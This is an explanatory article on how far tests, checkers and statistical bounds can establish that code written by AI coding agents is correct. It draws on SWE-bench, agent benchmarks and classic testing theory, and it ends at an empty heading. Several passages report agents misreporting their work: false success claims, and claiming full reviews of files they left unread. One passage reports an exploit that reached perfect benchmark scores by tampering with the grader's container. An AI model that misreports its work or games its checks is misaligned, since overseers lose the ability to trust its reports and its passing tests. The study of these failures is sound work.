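# How far tests and other automatic checks can establish that AI-written software is correct

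## What it means to check an agent's work automatically

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results in a loop until it reports that a programming task is finished. Agents now write programs that few people will ever read line by line. People who use these programs rely on automatic checks instead. They run the program, or run tests against it, and accept it if the results are correct. People have asked how much a passing test shows since software testing began, but the question matters more now because the same agent often writes the code, chooses the tests and reports the outcome.

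### What an agent delivers

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, sends it the user's request as text. The model outputs either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the output is a tool request, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the text and queries the model again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for the request "fix the failing tests": the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again.

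The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of another tool request. This stopping condition doesn't include a check of the program. Bolin calls the work complete only "from the agent's perspective", and Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes the agent as handing back "something it believes works".

Besides the message, the agent delivers an artifact that a check can examine: code, a patch (a set of changes to existing code), a built program, a file, a changed database or a proof. The message may describe the artifact incorrectly. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real session. A user complained that tables were missing from a database. The agent added code to create them and stated that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted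 the server and got the same errors. The new code was discarding every database command it received because each one began with a comment, so it did not create the tables. Of 435 work reports that the researchers sampled, 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support.

Agents' claims of success deserve the most suspicion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the record contradicted nine of the builders' final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. One agent vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls a completion claim "false success" when the state of the system contradicts it. On AppWorld, a suite of tasks in personal apps, false success made up 75.8% of failures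 among agents that signal completion explicitly.

An agent's account of its own checking is no more reliable. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files. In 68% of runs the agent left at least one file unread, and in 80% of those runs it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap in its report. So a useful check needs evidence from outside the model's own narrative, which Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, require before they call something verifiable.

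### The parts of a check

Every check compares a program with a specification, which is a statement of what the program must do. The specification may be a sentence in English or a formula. A test turns one piece of the specification into something a computer can run. It gives the program a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A test suite is a collection of tests.

The oracle is whatever supplies the expected result. It may be a person who works out the answer by hand, an older version of the program, or a second program written separately.

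A deterministic check always gives the same verdict on the same code in the same environment. Tests and compilers are usually deterministic, as are type checkers, which look for mismatched kinds of data without running the program. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes such tools as "deterministic sensors" for the harness. A second language model that reviews the code is usually not deterministic, since it may give a different verdict each time it reads the code. A deterministic check can still be wrong, because a test with an incorrect expected answer gives the same wrong verdict every time.

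### One small function and three checks

Suppose the specification is "return the median of a list of numbers". The median is the middle value once the numbers are in order, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. An agent delivers this:

```python
def median(xs):
    n = len(xs)
    mid = n // 2
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return xs[mid]
    return (xs[mid - 1] + xs[mid]) / 2
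```

The weakest check is whether the function runs. This one does, since it takes a list and returns a number without crashing, but that rules out little besides typing errors.

A stricter check uses two example tests, which require the function to return 3 as the median of 1, 3, 5 and 5 as the median of 2, 4, 6, 8. The function passes both, but it is wrong because it never sorts the list. Given 5, 1, 3, it returns the middle entry, 1, instead of the median, 3. The tests miss this fault because both example lists are already in order. A function that returned the ordinary average would also pass both tests.

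A third check generates thousands of random lists, runs each through both the agent's function and a trusted implementation, such as the median function in Python's standard library, and compares the answers. The trusted implementation is the oracle, so nobody has to work out the medians by hand. The faulty function fails this check almost at once. In a shuffled list of five different numbers, the median is in the middle position one time in five, so the chance that the function gets ten such lists right is (1/5)¹⁰, about one in ten million.

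Agreement on thousands of lists is far better evidence than two examples, but it doesn't show what happens on inputs the generator never produces, such as an empty list. Serious projects combine these kinds of checks. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that agents wrote in Ada/SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs. The agents had no say in whether their code was correct. The code had to reproduce published answers for specific inputs and work with independent programs such as OpenSSL. The strongest check was a machine-checked proof, which covers all inputs.

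Suppose the agent repairs the median function by sorting the caller's own list in place. The function now returns the right answer for every list, so it always passes the third check. But it also reorders the caller's data, which may break other code that relies on the original order. The check compares only the returned values, so no number of random lists would reveal this. Someone would have to compare the input list before and after the call.

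Those two checks differ in what can conveniently be called the "verification surface", which is the part of an artifact's behaviour that checks can observe, together with the checks that someone runs on it. The label is loose, and "surface" has other senses in the literature. *OpenComputer* (2026), which builds checkers for desktop applications, uses "inspectable state surfaces" for the parts of an application's stored state that a checker can query. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), the surface is the command, web route or screen that a user would use, rather than the internal functions behind it. The choice of surface can determine the verdict. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Veritas* that an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it, and that only the database shows whether it did.

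### False acceptance and false rejection

A check can accept faulty code or reject correct code. The first error is a false acceptance, which happened when the two example tests passed a faulty median function. The second is a false rejection, which would happen if a test compared printed text and expected "3" where a correct function prints "3.0".

The share of incorrect programs that a check accepts is easy to confuse with the share of accepted programs that are incorrect. The second also depends on how many programs were incorrect before checking. For example, a check might accept every correct program and one in ten incorrect ones. If 90 of 100 programs are correct, it accepts 91, of which one is incorrect. If only 10 are correct, the same check accepts 19, of which nine are incorrect.

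Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured both numbers for ten agents that work through a command line. They compared each agent's check of its own first complete solution with the official grader's verdict. On average, the agents' checks caught 61% of the wrong solutions and passed 90% of the right ones. But only 52% of the solutions that passed the agents' checks were right, which implies that most of the first solutions were wrong.

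### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Much of the evidence about agents' code comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from 12 popular Python projects. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) and kept those that the project had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the new tests on the code before and after the human fix and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. Many later studies use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators screened.

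The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. As Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, the human fix and the tests that came with it stay behind for grading. When the agent has finished, the harness applies its patch and runs two groups of tests:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** failed because of the bug and should pass now. Every task has at least one.
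- **Pass-to-pass tests** passed before and should still pass. They guard against a fix that breaks something else. Jimenez and colleagues give a median of 51 further tests per task for this purpose.

The patch counts as a success only if every test in both groups passes. A partial fix therefore scores the same as no fix (*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, 2026).

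The artifact here is the patch, and the specification is the issue text. The oracle is a set of tests that human developers wrote to check their own fix, not to judge other people's solutions. These tests may require a detail that isn't in the issue, which leads to false rejections, or fail to check requirements clearly stated there, which leads to false acceptances. Auditors have since found enough of both errors to matter.

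### Three conditions for trusting a verdict

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers run reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the result of a check can become the model's reward. When it does, a wrong result harms the model as well as making its score inaccurate. The survey lists three conditions for a reliable check: execution reliability, specification adequacy and verifier integrity.

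Execution reliability means that the check ran properly. A "fail" may only mean that a server was down, and a change from "fail" to "pass" can also mislead. *SWE-Factory* (2025) tried to automate SWE-bench's before-and-after filter by reading exit codes, the numbers that programs return when they stop. In one case, a structural error kept the tests from running before the human fix, so the exit code indicated failure. After the fix, the error was gone and all 21 tests passed, so the exit code changed to success as if a bug had been repaired.

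A sound harness therefore distinguishes a wrong program from a missing verdict. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* has separate counts for patches whose tests ran and did not pass and patches that produced no result, and it flags failures that probably came from the environment. It also warns that the harness stores verdicts under a run's name, so anyone who submits a new patch under an old name gets the old patch's verdict back.

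Specification adequacy means that the check represents the task. The two median tests ran without problems but did not adequately represent the task. The survey cites experiments in which a check that covered only the observed cases rewarded models for listing those cases instead of finding the general rule.

Verifier integrity means that the agent cannot alter the check or the evidence the check uses. An agent that can edit files can often edit tests. Zhang, Bai and colleagues report an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks without solving any tasks. The official graders ran their tests inside a container (an isolated computing environment) that the agent or its patch could modify, then accepted the output as valid.

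### What makes a verdict repeatable

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code, so a single run of it is weak evidence of whether the code is correct. The cause usually lies outside the program. Most programs use libraries that other people maintain, and a new release of one can change a test's result unless the test harness fixes the exact version of each. Tests with random inputs need a recorded seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" sequence. Without it, a test of a median function that is wrong for one list in ten thousand may fail today and pass tomorrow, and nobody can recover the list that caused the failure. A test that expects a customer to be 40 years old will start to fail on the customer's next birthday unless the harness sets the date. A test that fetches something over the network depends on a machine that someone else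 controls, so the usual remedy is to store a reply and use it in every run.

The checks should also run in a fresh environment. An agent may install a package or leave a file behind while it works, and its program may then run only on that machine. SWE-bench builds a separate container image for each task, with the project installed as it stood before the fix. Luo and colleagues replayed each agent's recorded commands in a new environment before grading the result, and excluded from that analysis the runs they could not faithfully reconstruct. Old software can make it impossible to recreate an environment. *TDD-Bench Verified* (2024) starts from the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified but drops seven because their environments could not be recreated.

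The simplest safeguard is to run the check again. One of the tests Zhang, Bai and colleagues apply to official graders is that three repeated runs must agree. Repetition exposes flaky tests but not a wrong oracle, which gives the same verdict every time.

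## What a program must expose before it can be checked

Repeating a check is useful only if the check can reach the behaviour in question. A test can't show that a shop refuses to sell an expired product unless it can make a product expire, and it can't show that a message went out unless sending one leaves some trace. Software testers call these two requirements controllability and observability.

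### Controllability and observability

The terms "controllable" and "observable" come from control engineering. A system is controllable if an engineer can steer it into any desired state by choosing its inputs, and observable if the engineer can work out its state from its outputs. For programs, *How Testable is Business Software?* (Schrammel, 2020) quotes the testing specialist Robert Binder, who says a tester must be able to control a component's input and internal state and observe its output. A tester who lacks that control can't be sure what caused a result. A wrong result can also pass for a right one if, as *Improving the Testability of Object-oriented Software during Testing and Debugging Processes* (2013) explains, the error is in an output the tester cannot see.

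Schrammel illustrates each problem with a few lines of Java. In the first example, a product expires 30 days after its creation, and a method reports whether it has expired. The method reads the computer's clock, so a test of the "expired" case would have to wait 30 days. If the caller supplies the clock instead, a test can use one set to a later date. In the second example, a method sends a message through a network client. If sending fails, the method catches the error, logs it and returns normally. A test can swap in a fake client that always fails, but the method returns the same way whether or not the message was sent.

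Schrammel analysed 40 open-source Java projects with about 8 million lines and found that on average 21% of the lines were not unit-testable. A fast test of one small piece in isolation could not properly control or observe them, for reasons that included their use of files, networks, clocks and random numbers. The analysis flags only definite problems, so the true share may be higher. The projects date from 2020 or earlier, so the figure does not show whether AI agents write code that is easier to test.

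### Return values, exit codes and files

A return value is the easiest thing to check. Checking it can show that a median function didn't sort its input, but it won't show that the function reordered the caller's list. An exit code reveals a crash, but a program that catches its own errors can do nothing useful and still exit with a success code. *Your Coding Agent Should Watch Its Own Work Run* (2026), an article by a developer who has agents test web pages in a browser, describes a script meant to fail if any of four quality scores is too low. An early version skipped missing scores, so a page with no accessibility score could pass.

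Files preserve detail that is hard to see on a screen. In an example from *OpenComputer*, an agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two adjacent spreadsheet cells but typed both words into one. The screenshot looked almost right, but the file recorded which cell held what. However, a file may not show how its contents look on screen. A diagram file lists boxes and connectors, but it can be hard to tell from the list whether an arrow appears to join the right two boxes.

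The check also has to read the right file. In *StateAct* (2026), one agent operates a computer and a second agent checks its work. The second agent has to find the file or database that the task names, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the first agent created.

### Stored state and network replies

A database query can reveal that a record is missing even when the screen shows a success message. *FullStack-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated website whose form accepts a submission and displays a success notice, although the site has no database and stores nothing.

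A single query after the task doesn't show what the database contained before it. If the task was to mark an order as paid and the order was already marked as paid, the final state is the same whether or not the agent did anything. The agent may also have changed records that the query doesn't cover. Zhang and colleagues therefore give a checker snapshots of the database from before and after the task. *Task-State Governance* (2026) similarly requires that screenshots used for checking show evidence of the requested change and the old values of any fields that the task protects.

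Programs that run on a server can also be checked from outside, by sending them requests and examining the replies. *BackendForge* (2026) grades generated services only this way. Each of its 56 tasks comes with a machine-readable list of the requests the service must accept, and the tests send 24,798 requests in all. This method reveals when a service rejects valid requests or returns the wrong data, but not where the data came from, and a server can return plausible but invented records.

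Lu and colleagues had agents build websites from 101 descriptions. A judging agent then sent requests to each site and decided from the replies whether its functions worked. In a stricter count, a test passed only if the database logs also showed the right activity. The stricter count lowered the pass rate of WebGen-Agent, the best of the earlier systems, from 67.2% to 39.6% on these tests, but only from 61.4% to 56.0% on tests that clicked through the pages in a browser. They report that the earlier systems often used mock data instead of a working back end. The pass rate of the researchers' own system fell only from 83.4% to 77.8%, so the requirement can be met, though they designed both the system and the benchmark.

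### Pages, screenshots, logs and timings

A browser holds each page as a tree of text, fields and buttons. A check that reads this tree can find a missing button or a wrong label without interpreting an image, but it can easily miss another element that covers the button and blocks it. A screenshot shows the obstruction, but not whether the button does anything. In an Anthropic experiment, an agent built a program for making video games. The characters appeared on screen, but nothing responded to the controls. The connection between the characters and the running game was broken, and nothing visible in the interface showed where.

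A grader has to operate a web page to check that its features work. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebCraftBench* that graders who read the source code or look at one screenshot can credit features that no user can reach, for instance because a button on the first page is broken. But when a testing agent operates the page and fails to use a feature, the feature may be broken or the agent may not have found it. A grader who can't tell which will sometimes reject a working program.

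Logs preserve events that have disappeared from the screen, such as an error message that scrolled past in a terminal. But they contain only what someone programmed the software to record, so a fault that raises no error may not appear in them. Timings can reveal a slow start, but not whether the program's answer is right. A trace, which records the steps a program took, can show that a request never reached the database. Liu and colleagues create a simple trace by attaching a counter to every JavaScript statement in an application. The counters show their testing agent which statements it has not yet exercised, but not whether the statements that ran produced the right results.

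### A form that saves the wrong record

*Your Coding Agent Should Watch Its Own Work Run* includes an exercise that combines several of these checks. A user types "Return the library book" into a form and clicks Submit. The expected results, which were fixed before the form was written, are the message "Saved N001" and a complete list of stored records containing one entry, with the identifier N001 and the user's text.

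In one deliberately faulty version, the program stores the record as N002 but displays "Saved N001". The button works and the message is the expected one, so a screenshot of the message doesn't reveal the fault. The script detects it only by reading the stored records and comparing them with the list. It reads them again after reloading the page. The server in this small exercise keeps its records in memory, so the check doesn't show whether they would survive a restart. In an application with a database, the script would query the database itself after the save.

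In another version, which has the opposite fault, the correct record is already in storage but an overlay covers the Submit button. A check of stored state alone passes, even though the attempted click fails. The screenshot shows the overlay blocking the button.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often checks that rely on one kind of evidence accept failed work. Its agents operated existing applications instead of writing new ones, but the checker's job is similar, because it must decide from an application's state whether the work is done. One checker was a language model that judged screenshots. Another was a script that a model wrote for the task, which queried the application's state once. The paper's own checker first explores the application, then combines readings of the screen and of stored state. The table gives the share of failed runs that each checker accepted,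 taking the benchmarks' official graders as correct.

| Applications | Screenshot judge | Generated script | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% |
| Desktop programs | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% |
| Scientific software | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% |

The generated scripts did little better than the screenshots, and slightly worse on Android. Access to stored state doesn't help if the script checks the wrong place, which happened when the model wrote it without first inspecting the application. Some of VeriCUA's advantage comes from withholding a verdict on 18% to 30% of runs, which the researchers counted as rejections.

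### How OpenComputer builds its checkers

OpenComputer shows how much work it takes to build checkers that read the right place. It covers 33 desktop applications and 1,000 tasks, and an agent wrote the checkers.

The agent first lists everything in an application that a program could inspect, such as document contents, preferences, bookmarks, history and plugins. It then matches each item with the most reliable way to read it. It may use the debugging interface for a browser, a programming interface called UNO for LibreOffice, and a database query for an application that keeps its settings in a small database. If nothing better is available, the agent reads the saved file.

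Next, the agent writes query commands, which report the current state, and check commands, which test a condition, such as whether a certain tag exists. Both return JSON, a structured text format, so another program can compare exact values. An application has 17.7 of these commands on average, and a task uses about seven checks. One task in Zotero, a program for managing references, is to create a collection called Papers, with Vision inside it and Object Detection inside that. The checks test whether all three exist and whether each of the inner two is directly under the right parent.

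The agent then tests the checkers as it would any other software. It writes cases that should pass and cases that should fail, including cases where files are missing or applications are closed, and runs them all against the real program. Any command that fails goes back for repair.

Many errors remained in the checkers even after these tests. The researchers had an agent carry out 450 fairly simple tasks and froze the computer's final state after each one. They then compared the checker's verdict with the verdict of a language model that had reviewed the whole run. The two disagreed on at least one requirement in 159 runs, and the checker was wrong in 76 of these. An automatic procedure that could change the checker, but not the recorded state or the goal, repaired 68 of the 76 within three attempts.

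People also judged 120 completed tasks. The final checkers matched the human verdict on 113 of them, and a language model working from screenshots and the record of the agent's actions matched it on 95. Before the repairs, the checkers matched human verdicts 85.2% of the time, only about six percentage points more often than the language model, so much of their final lead came from the repairs. The repair procedure starts from a disagreement between the checker and the language model, so it can't find errors they share.

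### OpenAI's account of a product written by Codex

A team that builds its own software can decide from the start what to expose. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product in which Codex wrote every line, including the tests. Over five months, a team that grew from three engineers to seven directed Codex to produce about a million lines through roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. People could review the changes but didn't have to. As Codex produced more code, people's time for testing became the bottleneck, so the team gave Codex the means to inspect the running product.

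The engineers gave each change its own running copy of the application. They connected Codex to the developer tools in the Chrome browser, which let it navigate pages, take screenshots and read page structure. Codex could reproduce a bug, edit the code, restart the application and try again. Each copy also had its own logs, performance measurements and traces, which Codex could search with standard query languages. The system discarded them when the task ended.

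This turned some vague demands into checks. An engineer could ask Codex to make sure the service started in under 800 milliseconds. Codex could start its copy of the service, query the measured time and keep editing until it was under the limit. Another request was that no step in four important user journeys take more than two seconds. Timings vary from run to run, so a program close to the limit can pass one run and fail the next.

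This is a company's account of its own project, which it built with a tool it sells. It has no comparison group, such as a second team building the same product without the browser access and the logs, and it doesn't report how many faults reached users. The team itself estimated that the work took about a tenth of the usual time. Lopopolo also warns against assuming the results would carry over to other projects without a similar investment.

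Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, notes in a response titled *Harness Engineering* that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Böckeler's main criticism is that the measures are meant to improve the code's internal quality but don't verify what the product does. That seems a little too strong, since Lopopolo describes Codex operating the application to confirm its fixes. But Lopopolo gives no figures on how often a confirmed fix was correct.

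### What exposure costs

Checkers need maintenance because they depend on details that developers can change. OpenComputer's checker for darktable, a photo program, looked for tags in the database library.db, but the installed version kept their definitions in data.db. The checker treated the resulting errors as evidence that the tags didn't exist. It marked four of ten requirements as unmet, although the agent had met them all.

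A checker can also go out of date when only the data changes. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested generated checkers on tasks whose wording stayed the same while the starting data changed. One task was to assign an item to someone without changing its status. The status was "Active" when a model wrote the checker, and the model copied that word into the code. When the item started as "Dormant", the checker rejected the correct result and accepted one that had wrongly changed the status to "Active". Most checkers did better. Of the 96 that the model DeepSeek Flash wrote, 89 judged every original case correctly, and 83 did so after the starting data changed in a way that mattered.

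Checks that operate a whole application are also expensive. Anthropic's second attempt at the game maker used one agent to plan and another to test the running program. It produced a game that worked, but cost over 20 times as much as the first attempt. Testing accounts for only part of the increase, because the planning agent also made the project much larger. Exposing state in older software that wasn't designed for it adds further expense, and Böckeler doubts that this will always be worthwhile.

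Another drawback is the security risk, because a checker that can read everything often has enough access to do damage. On Android, VeriCUA's harness has root access, which gives it full control of the device. Sun and colleagues limit the checker to a fixed list of reading commands, reject inputs that could inject other commands, and compare the data before and after each check to confirm that nothing changed. A browser agent needs similar limits because it can send messages and buy things as well as read pages. Exposed state can also reveal the answer to the agent under test, so *ComponentBench* (2026) keeps its expected values out of the page's text, labels and structure.

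Finally, teams may come to measure whatever is easy to expose. For example, they may measure start-up time, which is a single number, and not whether a new user can understand the first screen. OpenComputer tried to avoid this by having a model propose realistic tasks before showing it which checks existed. But it still left 17 tasks out of the benchmark because a program could not fully check the result, such as when success depended on how a diagram looked. Its scores therefore don't measure how well agents do on those tasks.

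## What a finite set of tests can prove

Even when a checker can observe everything it needs to about a program, the program may accept far more inputs than anyone could try. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) concluded that testing can be used to show that bugs are present, "but never to show their absence", a line programmers still quote. His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its lifetime, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for.

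Dijkstra's remark is too strong for functions with few possible inputs. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay named after the remark, points out that trying every input proves such a function correct. Faster hardware has also increased the number of inputs that can be tried. A computer that checked a billion products a second would get through all of Dijkstra's pairs in about seven months. The same computer would need about 10²² years for pairs of 64-bit numbers, however, and a function that takes a list of any length has infinitely many possible inputs, so they can never all be tried.

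The more parts a program has, the less likely it is to be correct. Dijkstra estimates that if each of N parts is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability of about pᴺ. A program with a thousand parts, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has about a 37% chance of being correct.

### When passing tests would amount to a proof

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that a finite set of tests can show the absence of errors under certain conditions. Their theory concerns test criteria, which are rules for what counts as a thorough set of tests. "Run every line at least once" is a criterion, and many different test sets satisfy it. Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey from 1997, restate the two conditions that a criterion must meet:

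- **Reliability:** if the program passes one test set that satisfies the criterion, it passes all of them.
- **Validity:** for every error in the program, some test set that satisfies the criterion reveals it.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program contains an error but passes a test set that satisfies the criterion. By validity, the program fails some other set that satisfies the criterion. But by reliability, it must pass all such sets or fail them all, so the program can't contain an error.

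The median function that never sorts its list shows how hard it is to meet both conditions. The criterion "one list of three numbers and one list of four" is valid, because a test set containing 5, 1, 3 can satisfy it and reveal the fault. It isn't reliable, because a set that pairs 1, 3, 5 with a sorted list of four also satisfies it but doesn't reveal the fault. If the criterion also requires both lists to be in ascending order, the function passes every test set that satisfies it, so the criterion becomes reliable but is no longer valid.

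This trade-off is general. Zhu and colleagues cite a 1980 result by Weyuker and Ostrand that, for any given program, every criterion is reliable, valid or both. If no test set that satisfies the criterion reveals a program's fault, the program passes them all, so the criterion is reliable. A tester can't know whether a criterion has both properties without already knowing something about the fault the tests are meant to find.

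Howden proved in 1976, as Zhu and colleagues report, that no computable criterion guarantees both properties. The difficulty is linked to the halting problem: Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever stops. For any program Q, we can write a second program that accepts a number n, runs Q for n steps, and returns 0 if Q is still running and 1 if it has stopped. This second program meets the specification "always return 0" only if Q never stops. If some procedure could choose a finite, conclusive set of tests for every program, anyone could run those tests on the second program and learn whether Q stops. Turing showed that this is impossible in general, so no such procedure exists.

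The result doesn't rule out conclusive tests in special cases. Hamlet (1985) notes in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness* that they exist for some restricted languages and for programs whose form the tester already knows. For example, if the program and its specification are both known to be linear formulas in one variable, two test points settle whether they agree, but ordinary software isn't guaranteed to have such a simple form.

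### How many passes limit the failure rate

Even when tests can't prove a program correct, they can put an upper bound on how often it fails. Suppose a tester draws inputs independently and at random from those the program receives in real use, and an oracle judges every result correctly. If the program fails on a share p of real-use inputs, it passes one test with probability 1−p and N tests in a row with probability (1−p)ᴺ.

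The tester wants to exclude a failure rate of θ or more. A program that bad passes all N tests with probability at most (1−θ)ᴺ. For confidence C, this must be no more than 1−C. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1−θ) is negative, gives the number of tests required:

N ≥ ln(1−C) / ln(1−θ)

| Failure rate to exclude | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
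| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a program's failure rate is below a small limit θ takes about 3/θ tests with no failures, so a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests. If any test fails, this calculation no longer applies.

The last figure in the table comes up in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997), which describes a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Its design allowed it to fail on at most one in 1,000 of the occasions when the reactor needed shutting down. The utility company could simulate these occasions in realistic proportions, and everyone involved accepted that the testers could tell a correct response from an incorrect one. The company planned 5,000 trials with no failures, more than the 4,603 required.

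The confidence level means that a program with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would pass 4,603 tests at most one time in 100. It isn't the probability that this particular program has a failure rate below 0.1%, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before testing. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that combine the test results with such prior assumptions. Littlewood and Wright find that a tester who initially treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely needs almost the same number of tests, 4,602.

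Littlewood and Wright also use that assumption to predict future behaviour. After 4,602 passes, the chance of getting through the next 1,000 uses without a failure is about 82%, and the chance of getting through the next 4,603 is exactly 50%. They call it "dangerously misleading" to act as if the failure rate were known to be 0.1%, because there is still a 1% chance that it is higher, possibly much higher.

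### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a life-critical system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. Such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but a single failure is too little data for a good estimate.

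Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, also examined a proposed shortcut. Failures usually become rarer as developers repair each fault they find, and a statistical model can extrapolate from that trend. For one experimental program, the model predicted that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would take 340,000 years of testing.

These times are for tests that run no faster than the system does in service. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the same calculation gives only about 16 days. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that rate would save no time. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Most software that agents write does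 not need a failure rate of one in a billion, but a claim that it almost never fails requires the same kind of evidence.

### Hand-picked tests and repaired programs

The bound depends on how the tester chose the inputs. Most test suites are not random samples, because developers write tests for cases they thought of, such as an empty list, a negative number or a recent bug. Such tests often find more faults than typical inputs would, but passing 59 of them doesn't rule out a failure rate of 5%, because nobody knows how the chosen cases relate to the ones users will meet. The same applies to the dozens of existing tests that SWE-bench runs on each patch.

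Random inputs don't solve the problem unless they resemble real ones. Hamlet gives the example of a program that reads radar signals. Real signals have a structure that almost all random inputs lack, so a program could handle millions of random inputs correctly and fail on the first real signal. A tester can sometimes use recorded signals or, for a payroll program, old payroll files. But Hamlet doubts that any single distribution describes the use of a large program made up mostly of special cases, since correct behaviour in one part is little evidence of correct behaviour in another. And an attacker looking for an input that breaks the program won't choose inputs the way ordinary users do.

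Hamlet also objects that the number of tests doesn't depend on the size of the program. By the formula, 45 passes give 90% confidence in a success rate of at least 95%, whether the program has ten lines or a million. This seems less odd given that the formula limits how often users meet a failure, not how many faults the program contains. A program with thousands of faults may rarely fail if they are in features that hardly anyone uses.

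Repairs cause a different problem, which matters more for coding agents because they often keep changing the code until the tests pass. Littlewood and Wright observe that a system will eventually pass a 4,603-trial test if someone repeats the test often enough, even without repairs. For example, a program that fails on 5% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 59 random tests. If an agent makes 20 changes that leave the failure rate at 5%, and each version is given 59 new random tests, the chance that at least one version passes is about 63%.

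Agents usually rerun the same tests, which is even worse. The agent learns from each failure which inputs its code must handle, so the final pass shows only that the code works on those inputs. Hamlet imagines the programmer as an antagonist who knows the tests in advance and adjusts the program to pass them while leaving it wrong. An agent can do the same without intending to, because a loop that stops only when the tests pass will always end with a pass if it ends.

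To use the bound after a repair, a tester needs new inputs and must account for the earlier failure. Suppose the reactor system fails on trial 1,000. Littlewood and Wright's first rule then requires 5,635 more trials without a failure, about a thousand more than the original test. If the failure comes on the last planned trial, the rule requires only 2,033 more. Littlewood and Wright prefer a stricter rule, based on the chance of no failure in a set number of future uses, under which every failure makes the next test longer than the first. Both rules assume that the repair leaves the failure rate unchanged, so neither allows for a repair that introduces a new and worse fault.

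### How many of the programs that pass are correct

The bound applies to a single program, but someone who uses agents for many tasks may care more about what share of the accepted programs are correct. That share depends partly on the check's false rejection rate, α, and its false acceptance rate, β. Butler and Finelli use the older statistical terms for these, producer's risk and consumer's risk.

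Let r be the share of attempts that are correct. Correct programs that pass make up r(1−α) of all attempts, and wrong programs that pass make up (1−r)β. The share of passing programs that are correct is therefore

r(1−α) / (r(1−α) + (1−r)β)

Suppose a check rejects 5% of correct programs and accepts 20% of wrong ones. If 60% of attempts are correct, the probability that an accepted program is correct is 0.57/(0.57+0.08), or about 88%. If only 10% of attempts are correct, that probability is 0.095/(0.095+0.18), or about 35%.

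When most attempts are wrong, reducing false acceptances helps much more than reducing false rejections. If the check never rejected a correct program, the 35% would rise only to 36%. Reducing the false acceptance rate β from 20% to 2% would raise it to 84%. With Luo and colleagues' averages for command-line agents, the formula implies that roughly a third of the agents' first solutions were right.

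The false acceptance rate, β, depends on how the wrong programs fail as well as on the test suite. A program that fails on half of all inputs almost never passes 59 random tests, but one that fails on one input in 1,000 passes them 94% of the time. So if agents make fewer obvious mistakes, β may rise for the same tests even while r improves. Measured rates vary widely between benchmarks.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a wrong program will pass the tests. Suppose a task is beyond an agent's ability, so every attempt is wrong, but each has an independent 20% chance of passing. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one false pass is about 89%. A harness that keeps trying until something passes will usually deliver a wrong program for such a task and report success.

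Real attempts are rarely independent. An agent that misreads the specification once may misread it every time, and then the tests either catch the error in all ten attempts or miss it in all ten. Retries can be more or less dangerous than the calculation suggests, depending on which happens and on whether the agent learns from the failures what the tests require.

### Coverage and mutation score

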